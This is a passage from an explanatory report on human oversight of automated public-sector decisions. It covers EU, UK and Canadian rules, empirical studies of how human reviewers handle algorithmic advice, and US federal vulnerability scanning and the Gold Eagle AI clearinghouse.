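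Article 26 requires the body using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The body must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Before first use, public bodies must also assess the likely effects on fundamental rights and describe their oversight arrangements.

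"Support" ought to include enough time, but neither article limits how many cases one overseer can handle. A person seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act does not add a general right to have a person decide the case again.

The European Union's July 2026 amendments weakened the Act's general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Articles 14 and 26 did not change, so the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must still be competent.

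### Four ways out, and why adding a human isn't one

A system that falls within an Annex III use can still avoid the high-risk class. Under Article 6(3), the provider may exempt it if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate documents.
- It improves the result of human work that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished report.
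- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task, such as indexing or searching a file.

These exemptions never apply to systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their reliability, health or economic situation. The provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, but it must document its reasoning, register the system in an EU database and show that documentation to the authorities if they ask.

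The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret all four conditions narrowly. For example, a program that sorts visa documents into fixed folders may be exempt, but one that also labels some of them "less useful" probably isn't, because the labels influence what the official reads. Under the third condition, "proper" human review means looking again at the elements of the original assessment, and the system must flag a discrepancy and provide information about it.

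Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the draft, human involvement, such as an agency adding a reviewer, "has no effect on the classification", because it does not change what the system is for. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would be odd if providing that oversight also exempted them from the Act. A person's role can count only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished human work. Under M-25-21, by contrast, a sufficiently independent reviewer may take a use out of the high-impact class.

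The Commission's approach seems better. An agency's claims about its reviewers are hard to verify and can stop being true when it loses staff, whereas a system's purpose is stable and usually written down. The drawback is that some systems with excellent human review will still have to meet all the requirements.

Under paragraph 75, the Commission treats AI systems that jointly influence an individual decision as one system, to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. Suppose a benefits office links three modules: one extracts figures from payslips, another estimates whether the claimant has been overpaid, and a third drafts a demand for repayment. The extractor might be exempt by itself, but here it feeds the estimate, so the whole chain is high-risk.

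The same reasoning applies to AI agents that coordinate, as long as their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory component can stay exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence an individual case. An agency therefore cannot classify its tools only once, at purchase. A translation program that an official reads may be exempt, but it could lose its exemption when somebody connects it to an eligibility model.

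### Public benefits as a worked example

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The Commission interprets this list to include denying them. Eligibility includes how much a person should receive, and the benefits include unemployment, sickness, housing and family support. The table shows how the draft would treat tools in a benefits office.

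| What the tool does | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility, even though a case handler receives the recommendation |
| Flags sickness benefit claims for a fraud investigator | High-risk | A flag can lead to scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal |
| Ranks applicants for social housing | High-risk | The ranking affects who gets a home |
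| Answers legal questions about a particular claim | High-risk | The answers materially influence the case handler |
| Answers factual questions, such as a claimant's age | Exempt | It supplies existing facts without evaluating them |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The case handler must still review the relevant information in the reports |
| Translates applications | Exempt | The translation does not decide eligibility |
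| Compares completed eligibility checks with past practice | Exempt | It comes after the human assessment and proposes no outcome |
| Decides which official receives a file | Outside point 5(a) | It does not assess the claim |

The Commission calls the fraud flag high-risk even though a human investigator takes over every flagged case and decides whether there was fraud. Its reason is that the flag determines who faces an investigation. Even a claimant who is eventually cleared may wait weeks for a payment.

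The exemption for medical summaries is less certain because it depends on the case handler also reviewing the relevant information in the original reports. The summary may save little time if the handler reviews them thoroughly, but a handler who trusts it won't notice if it omits the crucial sentence. The provider decides whether to claim the exemption, but whether handlers actually review the reports will depend largely on the agency's workload.

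The draft also, oddly, excludes tax remission, on the ground that it is not a benefit as such. Software that assesses poor families for cash payments would therefore be classed as high-risk, while software that assesses them for tax relief might not be, even though the families would lose the same money if it made a mistake.

### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Rules for AI in regulated products take effect on 2 August 2028.

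Systems on the market before the December 2027 date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The grace period applies to a type and model of system, not just to units already in use, so an agency could apparently buy a model in 2029 that has not changed since 2027 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

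The guidelines are also unfinished. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and extended the consultation from June to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). Adoption was due by the end of the year, but there appears to have been no final version by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, according to the general part of the package, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). The Commission has yet to issue guidelines on the requirements themselves, including Articles 14 and 26.

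But Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an agency that waits until 2027 to think about its human reviewers may be breaking the law now.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. This puts into statute roughly what European regulators had taken "solely" to mean.

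The larger change is that the new rule permits most solely automated decisions with significant effects, which the old rule prohibited unless an exception applied. The organisation must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. Tighter limits remain where a decision relies on sensitive data. A disability benefit usually depends on health records, so a department that wanted to fully automate decisions about it would normally need explicit consent, or both legal authority and a substantial public interest. These limits would not apply to a benefit that depended only on income and rent.

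A human therefore has to review an ordinary case only if someone objects. That works for people who open the letter, understand it and have the energy to argue. Most recipients in Robodebt's pilots never responded, so many people might never get the human review they are entitled to.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, has been revising its guidance to fit the Act. Under its established advice on AI, reviewers must actively check a recommendation rather than routinely apply it. They need real influence over the result, including the authority and competence to go against the system, and should weigh other relevant factors alongside its output. Ministers can also make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful, so they could either rule out token review or approve it.

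The UK government's *AI Playbook* (2025) tells departments to keep meaningful human control at the right stages. It is guidance, so a claimant could not enforce it, though she could enforce the data protection articles.

### Canada's four impact levels

In Canada, the human role depends on the stakes of the decision. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, applies to federal departments and covers any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement. This includes rule-based systems, so the directive would have covered a Canadian equivalent of Robodebt.

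Before using a system, a department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the system, its data and the decision it supports. The score places the system on one of four levels:

| Level | Likely impact | Can the system decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | Yes |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | Yes |
| III | High; lasting and difficult to reverse | No, a human must make the final decision |
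| IV | Very high; permanent and irreversible | No, a human must make the final decision |

At Levels III and IV, the department must also build specific points for human intervention into the process. This is the clearest requirement for a human in the loop among the rules discussed here. It also makes explicit a reason that the European rules leave implicit, that a department must catch irreversible mistakes in advance because it can't correct them later, as it can with mistakes that are easy to undo.

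The weak point is the questionnaire, which the department completes itself. A system that scores up to 50 per cent of the maximum is rated Level II or below. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for mitigation, such as consultation and data checks, the assessment deducts 15 per cent of the raw impact score. This lowers a raw score of 58 per cent to 49.3 per cent (58 × 0.85) and moves the system from Level III to Level II. Good safeguards can therefore remove the requirement that a human make the final decision, even though the harm from a wrong decision may be just as hard to reverse. Departments must publish the results, so outsiders can at least challenge them.

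Canada's immigration department has divided the work less formally. For some visitor visas, its software can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility criteria, but only an officer can refuse an application, so a person considers every refusal. Wrongly finding an applicant eligible may still harm the public.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Trigger | Human role | Remedy for the person affected |
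|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, including a score on which the decider draws strongly | A person must genuinely take part unless contract, consent or law allows automation | Human intervention and a right to contest under contract or consent; safeguards set by statute where a law authorises the decision |
| German section 35a | An administrative decision that a legal provision allows an authority to automate, with no discretion or margin of judgement | None before the decision | The usual objection or court challenge |
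| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AI intended for a use listed in Annex III, unless exempt under Article 6(3) | Competent people must be able to oversee, override and stop the system; two must confirm most remote biometric matches | An explanation of the system's role, and a complaint to the supervising authority |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Usually none beforehand; stricter limits for sensitive data | Information, representations, human intervention on request and a right to contest |
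| Canadian directive | A federal system that makes or assists an administrative decision | A human final decision at Levels III and IV | An explanation, and whatever appeal or review the decision already carries |

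## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of a system's errors, but not reliably enough for an agency to assume they will. They do best when they have information about the case that the system doesn't. When they have only the system's advice and the facts it used, they often accept wrong advice and reject correct advice.

### Green's argument

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021, published in a law journal in 2022) makes the fullest case against relying on reviewers. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require,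 and that the policies therefore make flawed systems look safe.

Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss most of the controversial cases, because in those a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. In the research Green reviews, people generally could not tell when to depart from the software's advice, although policies that rely on discretion assume that officials can. The advice often made people's predictions more accurate, but they were typically wrong when they deviated from it.

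Green doubts that the usual conditions for meaningful review, such as authority and an understanding of the system, help much. US judges have full authority to depart from risk scores, and in several jurisdictions they have frequently used it to detain defendants whom the software recommended releasing. They have also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of a system's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, judges, law students and laypeople who saw a risk score gave risk more weight relative to other factors.

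Asking staff to check an algorithm's predictions is also odd, since agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff. This objection is persuasive for predictions such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, because nothing in the file can prove the score wrong. It is less persuasive for facts that staff can look up. Robodebt's staff, for example, could calculate a debt by hand and see that the average was wrong.

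Green's main example of human review being used to justify a doubtful system is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's 2016 ruling in *State v. Loomis*. The court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to affect any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it must be good enough to justify that influence, which a judge's discretion doesn't establish.

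### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Most of the research Green reviewed predates the language models that agencies now buy. Two experiments from March 2026 tested such models on benefits work.

For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide their claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group worked alone, while the others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

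| Share of suggestions that were correct | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Even the worst chatbots raised caseworkers' average accuracy, but accuracy fell sharply when a suggestion was wrong. On the easy questions, which unaided caseworkers answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds. Many of these caseworkers presumably knew enough to catch the error but followed the chatbot anyway.

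Caseworkers also ignored good advice. On the hardest questions, those whose chatbot was always right scored 65 per cent, against 22 per cent for those without help. They got about a third of the answers wrong even though the correct one was on the screen. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that people may not trust the chatbot or may be unable to tell good suggestions from bad. The second explanation would account for both following bad advice and ignoring good advice.

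The test may understate what reviewers can do, since the researchers asked participants not to use outside tools such as Google, while caseworkers can look up rules. Government eligibility officers also have more training and cover fewer programmes. However, the questions reflected mistakes those officers had made. The real chatbot that inspired the study answered 85 per cent of the questions correctly, so a caseworker asking it the same questions would get a wrong answer about one time in seven.

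*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with Colorado's unemployment insurance adjudicators, the government staff who decide claims. Adjudicators often have to question a claimant and a former employer whose accounts conflict. The trial used real past cases to test a tool the researchers had built to suggest topics and draft questions for the adjudicator to edit. Adjudicators rated the tool highly, and their work with it was much better than the historical record. But that work was no better, and no faster, than the work of adjudicators who did the same exercise without the tool.

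This tool didn't recommend decisions, so the trial couldn't measure how many bad recommendations the adjudicators would have caught. It does show that officials can like a system that doesn't improve their work, so an agency shouldn't treat their approval of a system as evidence that they are supervising it well. Comparisons with old records can also mislead. The adjudicators without the tool must also have done better than the historical record, perhaps because people take more care in a trial than with a full caseload.

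Habits can also change after a trial ends. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for Los Angeles caseworkers, in which use tended to decline.

### Following advice one already agrees with

Several experiments have found selective deference, in which people follow a system mainly when it confirms what they already think. Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem, and teaching reviewers to be more sceptical would not be enough.

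*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments, which comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. In it, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

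A third of the professionals chose without advice. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as the second group followed the fair one.

Neither AI had much influence on any single choice. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Yet this small influence was enough to change how they treated whole groups. They somewhat favoured women without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians with the generic AI. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

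Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In their account, people overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more when it shared their preferences. In their data, those preferences affected choices about as strongly with either AI as with none, so the fair AI neither added to people's discrimination nor restrained it.

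The generic AI predicted applicants' performance better than the fair one (about 91 per cent accuracy against 84.5 per cent in the hiring task), and the experiment paid people for picking good performers, not for being fair. Officials with a legal duty not to discriminate might have resisted the generic AI's recommendations more. But in follow-up interviews, professionals said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness.

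*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports similar behaviour among Dutch police officers who were given a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers will therefore reject bad advice if their intuition is sound, but prejudice will lead them to reject fair advice.

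Gaudeul and colleagues also cite experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in which people in the Netherlands judged teachers with the help of predictions that conflicted with other evidence. Participants deferred to an algorithm no more than to a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find this difference when they repeated the experiment with civil servants. They suspect that a recent Dutch scandal over false accusations of childcare benefit fraud had made officials more alert to discrimination. If they are right, reviewers' behaviour depends partly on recent news, which an agency cannot build into its procedures.

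### When the software is better than the reviewer

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. According to Wilson and colleagues' summary, the combination did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in decision-making tasks and rose in tasks that involved creating something. Combining the two reduced performance when the AI was better than the person, and improved it when the AI was not.

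This is a demanding comparison, because people can do better with AI than they would alone and still do worse than the AI would by itself. With a nearly perfect chatbot, the Los Angeles caseworkers scored 76 per cent, up from 49 per cent alone, but the chatbot would have scored far higher without them. Whether this counts as a success depends on whether an agency would otherwise have used the caseworkers alone or the chatbot alone. Giving officials a good tool will probably improve their decisions, but adding reviewers to an accurate system may make some of its results worse.

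The finding weakens the case for human reviewers as a safeguard. They improve accuracy most where the software is no better than they are, and agencies use such software mainly because it is fast or cheap. As AI improves, human review should make results worse on more tasks, unless the reviewer has information that the system lacks.

### What the call screeners had

The best evidence for human reviewers comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff screen calls about suspected child abuse and neglect. Software estimates how likely it is that a child will be removed from home within two years, and the staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's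 approval. Green mentions this result only briefly, as an exception to the general pattern, but it deserves more attention because the screeners were officials handling real cases.

The screeners had independent information, time and authority, all of which people in the laboratory mostly lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could consult the family's records, so a low score for a child in obvious danger looked wrong. They had time to gather this information because doing so was part of their normal work. Under county policy, the software did not dictate decisions, and supervisors had full discretion.

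The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had no independent information. The researchers limited the AI to characteristics that the professionals could also see. A reviewer without independent information can't discover that the system has the facts wrong, only disagree with how it weighs them.

In London's trials of live facial recognition, by contrast, officers who had to judge whether the computer had matched a passer-by to the right person believed its matches three times as often as the matches were correct, according to research that Green cites. An officer in the street can compare the passer-by's face with the picture on the screen, but has little time to look for other evidence.

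The Allegheny result comes from only one county, and nobody can tell which of the three advantages mattered most. The fault also produced scores that clashed with what screeners could see for themselves, but a system that consistently overrates the danger in poor families would produce scores that look plausible individually. A screener who also overrates that danger would have no reason to object.

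Interviews with other frontline officials also suggest that blind obedience is uncommon. Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* found that officials most often combined an algorithmic tool with their own judgment. Ignoring the tool was the next most common response, and deferring to it was rare. However, these are officials' own accounts, and people who defer without noticing would not report it.

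### Why the override rate settles little

Agencies can easily count how often officials change a system's result, and the numbers are often low. Between 2014 and 2019, software in Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who has reported domestic violence will be attacked again. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation found that police kept its score in about 95 per cent of cases.

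The Polish figure is probably as bad as it looks, since it is hard to believe that a short questionnaire sorted more than 99 per cent of people correctly. But an override rate alone cannot show whether a reviewer is any good. Suppose three officials each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and change 20 of them, giving all three an override rate of 2 per cent.

| Official | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones corrected | Correct ones spoiled | Errors left after review |
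|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a good system | 20 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| Careless, with a good system | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Passive, with a bad system | 300 | 15 | 5 | 290 |

The careful official removes most of the system's errors, the careless one doubles their number, and the passive one hardly changes it. Only someone who knows which recommendations were wrong can tell these officials apart.

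A high override rate is not reassuring either. The US judges often overrode risk scores, and on Green's reading of the evidence, their overrides mostly made matters worse. European and British regulators have nevertheless warned that a decision may count as solely automated if officials agree with the software too often. Green points out that this gives agencies a reason to want officials to disagree with the software, whether or not it is wrong. He argues that if an algorithm needs many overrides before anybody trusts it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

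Incentives also affect how often reviewers correct the system's errors. An official who agrees with the system normally has to do nothing further, while one who disagrees may have to write a justification and get a supervisor's approval. If he overrules the system and is wrong, the mistake is clearly his own. Under a heavy workload, even an official with serious doubts about a case may let the system's decision stand.

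### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, whose 2019 work Green cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, the nearest human takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the system and the people who chose it.

Green cites the Detroit police's wrongful arrest of a Black man after an incorrect facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the investigators, as did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy". The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline. The chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

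The investigators did a poor job, since they treated a computer match as proof. But software that is wrong 24 times in 25 needs an exceptionally sceptical user, and somebody senior decided to give it to ordinary detectives. Green would not excuse operators entirely. He would judge them by whether the agency should have used the algorithm at all, and whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to catch its mistakes.

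An agency can also exploit a reviewer's presence before anything goes wrong. Austria's public employment service defended an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise. When critics raised its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. These can't both be the main reason to use the algorithm, because if staff could reliably correct it, the service would have less need for its precision.

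### Green's alternative and its problems

Green wants to replace rules about individual reviewers with "institutional oversight", in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. He doesn't want agencies to run the software without a human.

The agency would first write a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. Green would rule out some uses, including facial recognition by police. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Software could do most or all of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People would decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. They would also decide alone by default in mixed cases, and the agency could add the algorithm only if tests showed that it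 improved their decisions.

An agency that planned to rely on reviewers would also have to test them, first in laboratory experiments with laypeople and then with the officials who would do the job. The public or an elected body would review the agency's report and could refuse permission. Green models this review on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council must approve surveillance technology before city departments use it, and on the US procedure in which federal agencies publish a draft regulation and answer comments on it. If the system went live, the agency would have to keep monitoring the reviewers.

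Robodebt would probably have failed such a review because the department had its own evidence that averaging was unreliable. Publishing that evidence before the scheme began might have helped more than adding another officer to approve the letters.

The Colorado trial shows that an agency can run the kind of test Green asks for, using its own staff and real cases, and learn something a satisfaction survey would have missed. But Magesh and colleagues warn that even a carefully designed trial cannot anticipate everything about real use. A reviewer who does well on 45 cases in a quiet room may do badly on the four-hundredth case of the month. A pre-launch test could then become another formality that makes a system look safe, which is Green's complaint about human oversight.

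Green's procedure requires two rounds of experiments and a public consultation. Doing this for each of the US government's 445 high-impact uses of AI would take years and would delay useful systems along with harmful ones. Green would apply the procedure only above some threshold of seriousness, so the delay would depend largely on where a government sets that threshold.

Public approval may also protect the majority rather than the people a system harms. A council can approve a surveillance system because most voters like it, even if its mistakes fall almost entirely on a minority. Green's list of prohibited uses is meant to address this, but legislatures disagree about what belongs on it, and the people most at risk often have the least say in that decision.

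Green's evidence is also mainly about accuracy and bias, but there are other reasons to have a human in the loop. A benefits officer who catches few of the software's mistakes may still be able to hear a claimant's explanation and give her more time to pay. Green can agree with this, since he accepts that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgment. But an agency should be honest about what its reviewer is for, and if the reviewer is there to listen, the agency needs some other way to find errors.

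The greatest risk may be that governments adopt only half of the proposal. Green would require agencies to assume human oversight doesn't work until they can show that it does. A short-staffed agency could accept this, dismiss its reviewers as useless and keep the algorithm.

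## How does automated security scanning work, and can people check its results?

Automated security scanning lists the devices on an agency's network, tests them for known weaknesses, and searches traffic and files for signs of an attack. People can check any single result but not all of them, because the tools produce far more than an agency's staff could read. Scanning has six steps, and one product may perform several.

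| Step | What the software does | Role of machine learning | What a person normally does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find devices | Probes network addresses and reads logs | Small | Traces devices that nobody recognises |
| Test for known weaknesses | Compares software and settings with a list of flaws | Small | Arranges a fix, or accepts the risk |
| Match known attacks | Compares traffic and files with descriptions of earlier attacks | Small in the matching itself | Writes or chooses the descriptions |
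| Flag unusual behaviour | Compares activity with a model of what is normal | Large | Looks for an innocent explanation |
| Rank alerts | Scores each alert for urgency | Often large | Sets the threshold and starts at the top |
| Pass alerts on | Sends them to staff or triggers a response | Varies | Investigates |

### Finding devices and their weaknesses

An agency can't protect a computer it doesn't know it has. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps defend civilian federal networks, therefore tells other agencies how often to look for theirs. CISA's *BOD 23-01*, a compulsory order known as a "binding operational directive", sets the minimum intervals, with a deadline of 3 April 2023.

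Agencies must search for devices automatically every seven days. The software typically sends a short message to each address in the agency's range and records which ones respond. It can also watch traffic, read logs or query a cloud system. The search covers almost anything with a network address, including servers, laptops, firewalls and printers, but not short-lived software containers or cloud services that another company manages. If 4,312 devices respond and the inventory lists 4,309, somebody has to find out what the other three are. One might be a printer that an office bought for itself, and another a forgotten server that hasn't been updated for years.

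Every 14 days, agencies must start testing all the devices they have found. The scanner identifies each device's operating system, applications and open ports (the numbered channels through which it accepts connections). It then checks these against information about known flaws, looking for old versions, missing updates and unsafe settings. Where possible, the scanner must log in with privileged credentials or run as a program on the device, because a scan from outside may detect only the information the device sends out about itself.

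Agencies must also update the scanner's list of flaws within 24 hours of a new vendor release, and start feeding results automatically into a dashboard within 72 hours. If CISA requests a special scan, the agency must be able to start it within 72 hours and hand over whatever results it has within seven days of the request. CISA accepts that a full scan of a large network may take more than 14 days, but agencies must still start on schedule.

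CISA does not require a person to confirm a finding before it reaches the dashboard. It calls the findings "suspected vulnerabilities", and some will be wrong. For example, a scanner may report an old version of a program as vulnerable although the supplier has fixed that version without changing its number. An agency needs human approval, from CISA, only if it wants to use a different scanning method, perhaps for specialised equipment. CISA also plans to automate part of its own oversight by collecting records of how often and how completely each agency scans. CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Improving Asset Visibility and Vulnerability Detection on Federal Networks* calls these records scanning logs.

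A single finding is fairly easy to check. A laptop that lacks an update today will probably still lack it tomorrow, so a technician can log in and look. But an agency with 20,000 devices and ten known flaws on each would have 200,000 findings a fortnight. Reviewing them at one minute each would take about 56 people working six hours a day for ten days. Many of the findings would be the same missing update on thousands of laptops, though, so a person could sensibly approve the update once and let software install it.

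Agencies also may not follow the intervals CISA has ordered. Starks (2026) reports in *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* that the DHS inspector general found more than 75 per cent of civilian agencies had missed a deadline in a separate CISA order on cloud security. The law requires agencies to comply with these directives, but the inspector general said CISA lacks the power to compel them.

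### Deciding what to fix first

With so many findings, an agency has to decide which ones can wait. On 10 June 2026, CISA issued a directive on this, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), which bases the urgency of a fix on four questions:

- Is the device exposed to the public internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of those that attackers are known to have exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
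- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the device?

CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every flaw that has a standard identifier, so the agency only has to work out whether its own device is exposed. Software can then rank the flaws without anyone at the agency considering each one. This is a reasonable use of scarce experts, because CISA's staff can study a flaw once so that each agency doesn't have to. But a central ranking cannot account for every local fact. A flaw in a little-used internal server may deserve more attention if that server holds the names of undercover officers.

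The new directive replaces two earlier ones on fixing flaws, the trade site ExecutiveGov reported. BOD 23-01 does not appear to be one of them, so its scanning intervals should still apply. According to CISA's notice of the directive (2026), agencies must also keep their systems open to CISA's scans and confirm every quarter which addresses they expose. In some cases they must check whether an attacker got in before the patch, because patching a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that authorises cloud services, requires providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

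Some deadlines leave little time for review. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. In two days, a team can decide which servers to update first, but it would hardly have time to discuss each one.

### AI that finds new flaws

Ordinary scanners look for flaws that somebody has already described, but AI models can now find new ones and work out how to exploit them. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) describes a "scramble" to use the models to find and patch flaws before attackers reach them. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that when CISA issued BOD 26-04, it cited AI as increasing the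 number of known flaws and shortening the time available to fix them. In July 2026 Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in its monthly updates, The CyberWire reported, although that total does not show how many AI had found.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and DHS 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with companies that volunteered. The clearinghouse's first task is to coordinate and "deconflict" scanning for software flaws. It must also discover and validate flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate the distribution of patches.

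The order does not explain why scans need deconflicting. One likely reason is that if eight organisations scan the same free software library, its few volunteer maintainers may receive eight reports of the same flaw. Another is that the people defending a network may mistake a friendly agency's scan for an attack and waste time investigating it.

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July and said it had already begun to collect and prioritise flaws and to coordinate the verification of scans. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that it coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them. At the launch, the administration had not specified who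 would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, which matters because a list of unpatched flaws would be very useful to an attacker. The project also depends on companies trusting it enough to share what they find, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

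The order requires flaws to be validated, but it does not require a person to validate them or approve findings. Validation is important because false reports waste the time of whoever maintains the software. If a program can use the flaw it reported to break into a test copy of the software, that is better evidence than a reviewer's approval. People are more useful for deciding whether a patch might break a system that has to keep running, such as one that handles payments. Section 2(f) requires the government's personnel office to expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists, but staff numbers are unlikely to grow as fast as the number of flaws.

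### Watching for attacks

Scans for weaknesses run on a schedule, while monitoring for attacks runs all the time. The simplest monitoring compares traffic and files with "signatures", which describe known attacks. A signature can be the address of a server that criminals control, or a fingerprint, which is a short code computed from a file's contents. If a file's fingerprint matches that of a known virus, the two files are almost certainly identical. But an attacker can change the fingerprint by changing a single character in the file. Security staff can write looser signatures to catch such variants, but these also catch more harmless files.

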